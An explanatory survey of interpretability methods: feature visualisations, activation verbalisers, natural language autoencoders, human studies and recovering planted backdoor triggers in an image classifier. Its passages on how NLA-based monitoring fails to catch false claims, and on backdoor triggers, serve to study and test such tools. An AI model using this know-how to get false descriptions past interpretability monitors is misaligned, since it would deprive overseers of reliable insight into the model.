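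An engineer examining her own detector is unlikely to face sabotage, but Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in an ordinary image classifier, Inception-V1. They generated a visualisation for each class, ran it through the network and compared its activations at every layer with those of photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the network, the visualisations scored close to 0, which means that the activations for a "cat" visualisation were about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes are. The similarity rose only in the last third, so the network evidently processed the visualisation largely differently from a photograph of a cat before reaching the same "cat" output.

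Geirhos and colleagues also proved that someone who knows only where a function is highest and lowest can infer very little about its other values. Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and another stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises sharply to 1. Both have a minimum at x = 0 and a maximum at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is 0. A visualisation shows roughly where a unit's response is highest, so without further knowledge of the network it can't guarantee a correct prediction of the response to an ordinary photograph. It may still often help in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

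The proof doesn't directly apply to matching inputs, which reproduce a recorded activation instead of an extreme one, but the comparison across layers does. The noise-like metamers suggest that an image can match the stall at the last layer and differ from it at all the earlier ones, so the engineer should include earlier layers in her first check. Geirhos and colleagues point out that an image can pass this test and still be misleading.

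*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responded to this criticism with a method that starts from a real photograph instead of noise. It alters the photograph to increase a chosen unit's response, with a penalty for moving the activations at an intermediate layer away from those of the original. The altered images passed the comparison across layers. On average, their activations were more similar to those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to each other. The starting photograph and the penalty make this result more likely, but it still shows that activation maximisation can avoid the different route.

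The same paper gives an example of added content. An iguana photograph changed considerably when the method increased its "school bus" score, even though "school bus" was among the classes that the iguana suppressed most. The search itself had created the evidence for a bus, but a viewer might conclude that the network had detected something bus-like in the iguana. The paper's remedy is to show the changes only where a heat map indicates that the original photograph supported the class, so the result depends on the heat map's quality. If the engineer uses this method to increase the stall's "car" score, she should do the same with stalls that caused no false alarm, since wheels might appear in those too.

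### Verbal descriptions compared with the input text

A verbal description of an activation can also be convincing without revealing anything about the model. For the question about ports and scanners, "a technical question about network scanning" would be a good description, but anyone could write it from the question alone.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's activations convey information that isn't in the input. It studies two methods in which a second language model, the verbaliser, receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them. Patchscopes inserts the last token's activation into the verbaliser without additional training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser and gives it the activations of every token at one layer.

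The first test used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the verbaliser's base model the original text and the question, but no activations. With Llama-3.1-8B, the control answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral-8B, the control reached 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A high score on these questions is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser found anything that wasn't in the text.

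They also trained an inverter on 8.8 million passages to recover the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer from the recovered text. This worked about as well as LIT on most of the six tasks. On the currency task, for example, this method was correct 82% of the time, compared with 79% for LIT. A verbaliser could therefore do well by reconstructing the input text and answering from its own knowledge.

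To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the first model on facts about invented people that the verbaliser had never seen. When a person's details fitted the associations of their name, LIT identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details between people, its accuracy fell to 3%, and the verbaliser's answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones. When they invented the names and the possible answers as well, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, so the verbaliser had apparently been guessing from the names.

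The zeros could also have occurred because the recorded activations did not contain the facts in an accessible form, even though the first model had learned them. In a follow-up with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the activations was correct only 18% to 38% of the time.

A reversed test avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, but not the first model, on facts about invented people. The first model's activations could not contain these facts, but LIT still gave answers that matched them 12% to 45% of the time, and Patchscopes did so 24% to 50% of the time. Some answers may have matched by chance, but the results are hard to reconcile with a verbaliser that only reports information from the activations.

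The study did not test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), and its models had only 8 billion parameters. But the engineer can easily copy its control by giving a language model the flagged question without any activations and asking what a model reading it would probably represent. Only claims that go beyond this answer could tell her something new about the activation, and she still has to verify them.

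### Reducing invented details

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces AVPO, a method that aims to reduce false details by separating reading an activation from answering questions about it. AVPO first reconstructs the input text from one activation, without access to any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the error was already in the reconstruction.

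AVPO first trains an inverter to reproduce the original texts from their activations. The inverter then writes eight reconstructions for each activation, and another model checks whether each one contains enough to answer a general question and a detailed one. A third score rewards correct names and numbers. Training then makes high-scoring reconstructions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO's best version beat the strongest earlier verbaliser by 17.1 percentage points on general questions and 9.3 on detailed ones. The same language model supplied most of the training scores and judged these results, which may have inflated the gains.

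That objection applies less to the clinical test, because fixed rules scored the names, ages and sexes. Zhao and colleagues used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text not in the training data. The table compares AVPO with three earlier verbalisers, including LatentQA, which Li and colleagues call LIT.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Age within two years | Correct sex |
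|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8% | 87% | 32% | 100% |
| Activation Oracle | 1% | 99% | 33% | 99% |
| LatentQA | 9% | 90% | 39% | 100% |
| AVPO, before preference training | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| AVPO, after preference training | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
| No activation or text | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

AVPO invented far fewer names but almost never recovered the right one. It had the lowest rate of invented names before the preference training, so the improvement seems to come from reconstructing the text first. The preference training made ages and sexes less accurate, and the final version was no better at identifying a patient's sex than a model with no information about the patient. The preference training also made the reconstructions more repetitive, and the share in which at least half the short phrases were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4% on the main test.

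On 250 harmful requests, the final version scored 0.77 at identifying what the user wanted, while the earlier methods scored at most 0.66. An engineer could therefore use AVPO to get the general subject of an activation, but should not rely on it for a name or a port number. Training also scores the reconstructions against the original text rather than the activation, so she would still need to run the forward-pass check on them.

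### Testing natural language autoencoders

An NLA has a built-in test, since its reconstructor has to recover the activation from the description. Several papers from 2026 examine whether descriptions that pass this test are true.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the original training on three open models and counted claims that the input text contradicted or did not support. During training, the reconstructions improved, but the share of such claims rose. The developers of NLAs had expected it to fall, because removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. An unsupported claim may still be true of the activation, since a model can infer things the text doesn't state, but a claim that contradicts the text is harder to defend.

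*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well reconstruction can expose a false claim. Given a true description, the test picked out the right activation from 40 candidates 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. The researchers then compared each true description with fluent versions altered to make one, two or four claims false. The true description gave the better reconstruction only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

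In the experiment, a false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Geometry helps explain the difference. The false claim did move the reconstructed activation, but almost at right angles to the existing error. If a reconstruction misses its target by 10 units and moves 1 unit sideways, the new error is √(10² + 1²) = 10.05, an increase of only 0.05. An engineer can therefore use a good reconstruction score to rule out a description of the wrong activation, but not to decide whether a claim such as "the final noun names a hacking tool" is true.

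*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related philosophical argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. For example, if the description is "the model is using cautious wording because it suspects a test", the part about cautious wording may be enough to identify the activation. The reconstruction will then be good whether or not the model suspects anything. The paper counts an explanation as faithful only if the state plays the role that the explanation gives it. Changing the state and watching the output tests this directly.

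It also argues that editing a word in a description is weaker evidence than it seems. If the reconstructor produces a different activation after the edit, the word evidently identifies a state, but the rest of the sentence may still be false. The experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" provides somewhat stronger evidence, because the edited activation changed the rhyme that the model wrote. The engineer could run a similar test on her probe by editing one claim, adding the resulting change in the reconstructed activation to the original activation, and checking whether the score changes.

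She should also assess each claim separately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this for 1,517 claims from an NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, checking whether each is true of the activation. According to Zhao and colleagues, the paper found that reconstruction may not validate individual claims, because it may capture only the general subject or rely on a private code between the two halves of the NLA.

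The problems may be partly fixable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLAs could be used to reveal knowledge that a model had not stated, detect that a hint had misled it, and catch it making something up. They reduced false claims and improved the results on these tasks with extensions such as using activations from several layers and positions. They found that all the results improved early in training, but longer training could make some worse. A lower reconstruction error is therefore a poor reason to prefer a later version of an NLA.

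### Whether generated images help people

An image can pass every technical check and still not help anyone understand the detector. Participants in the human study of HOG inversions had to recognise objects, but an explanation should also help people predict what the network will do.

In Borowski and colleagues' *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants saw images that strongly or weakly activated part of a network, then decided which of two new photographs activated it strongly. With synthetic images, they were correct 82% of the time (chance was 50%). With natural photographs, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy with synthetic images fell to 65%, and accuracy with natural photographs was still higher.

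*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) tested whether participants could predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's response, a task closer to diagnosing an error. The experiment had 323 online participants, two experts and more than 12,000 trials. Geirhos and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people often struggle to understand synthetic images. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced a newer method, MACO, and tested it on 191 people. One group saw no visualisations, which shows how well participants can guess from the photographs alone.

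Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the task of choosing between two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the feature. Participants should then have been correct half the time, but they reached 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, ViT-B/32, because they could still use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer.

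An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 as more interpretable than the transformer, at 83% against 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer. The flaw affects Borowski and colleagues' comparison between synthetic and natural images less, because both groups did the same task, but it makes 82% look less impressive.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that did not offer a wrong option for participants to eliminate. In one, participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Participants based their answers on a synthetic image made with MACO, nine natural photographs and heat maps. The table gives the results for six transformers. Click scores are scaled so that chance is 50, agreement measures how similar different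 people's descriptions were, and confidence runs from 1 to 5.

| Model | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although those features scored lowest on clicks and agreement. An engineer's confidence that she understands a set of pictures is therefore a poor substitute for a written prediction. All participants saw the synthetic image and the photographs together, so the study doesn't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

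Synthetic images have improved since 2020. *VITAL* (2025) reports user studies in which its images helped interpretation more than those of earlier methods, including MACO. The paper acknowledges that the method still has problems with complex arrangements of parts, as in an ambulance. Because natural photographs did so well in the older experiments, the engineer should still look at retrieved photographs alongside generated images.

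### Recovering planted faults

With a real error, nobody knows the correct explanation in advance. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training a ResNet-50 to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contained one of twelve triggers. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar skin or wood grain. The other four were objects that occurred naturally in photographs, such as a fork that made it answer "cicada".

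The study used nine methods to generate images from the faulty network, seven from earlier work and two new ones. In each survey, 100 people looked at the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. On average, people identified the right trigger no more than half the time with any one method, and no method generally worked when the trigger was a style. Visualising units inside the network helped less than visualising the output for the wrong class.

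One of the better methods, SNAFUE, generates synthetic patches, finds natural images with similar activations, and keeps the ones that most mislead the network when pasted into other photographs. Another group of 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together and did best overall, though the difference was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues point out that each method has its own prior, so using several together gives more complete information. This is a reason to repeat the stall experiment with a second prior.

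Casper and colleagues tested 16 heat-map methods on images that contained a patch trigger. Most of the methods struggled to locate the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

The experiment is from 2023, and newer generators might do better. Finding a real fault may be harder than finding a planted one, because planted faults usually have an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, and an engineer has no list of eight possible causes. But the engineer does have the photograph that caused the false alarm, while the people in the surveys had no example of the error.
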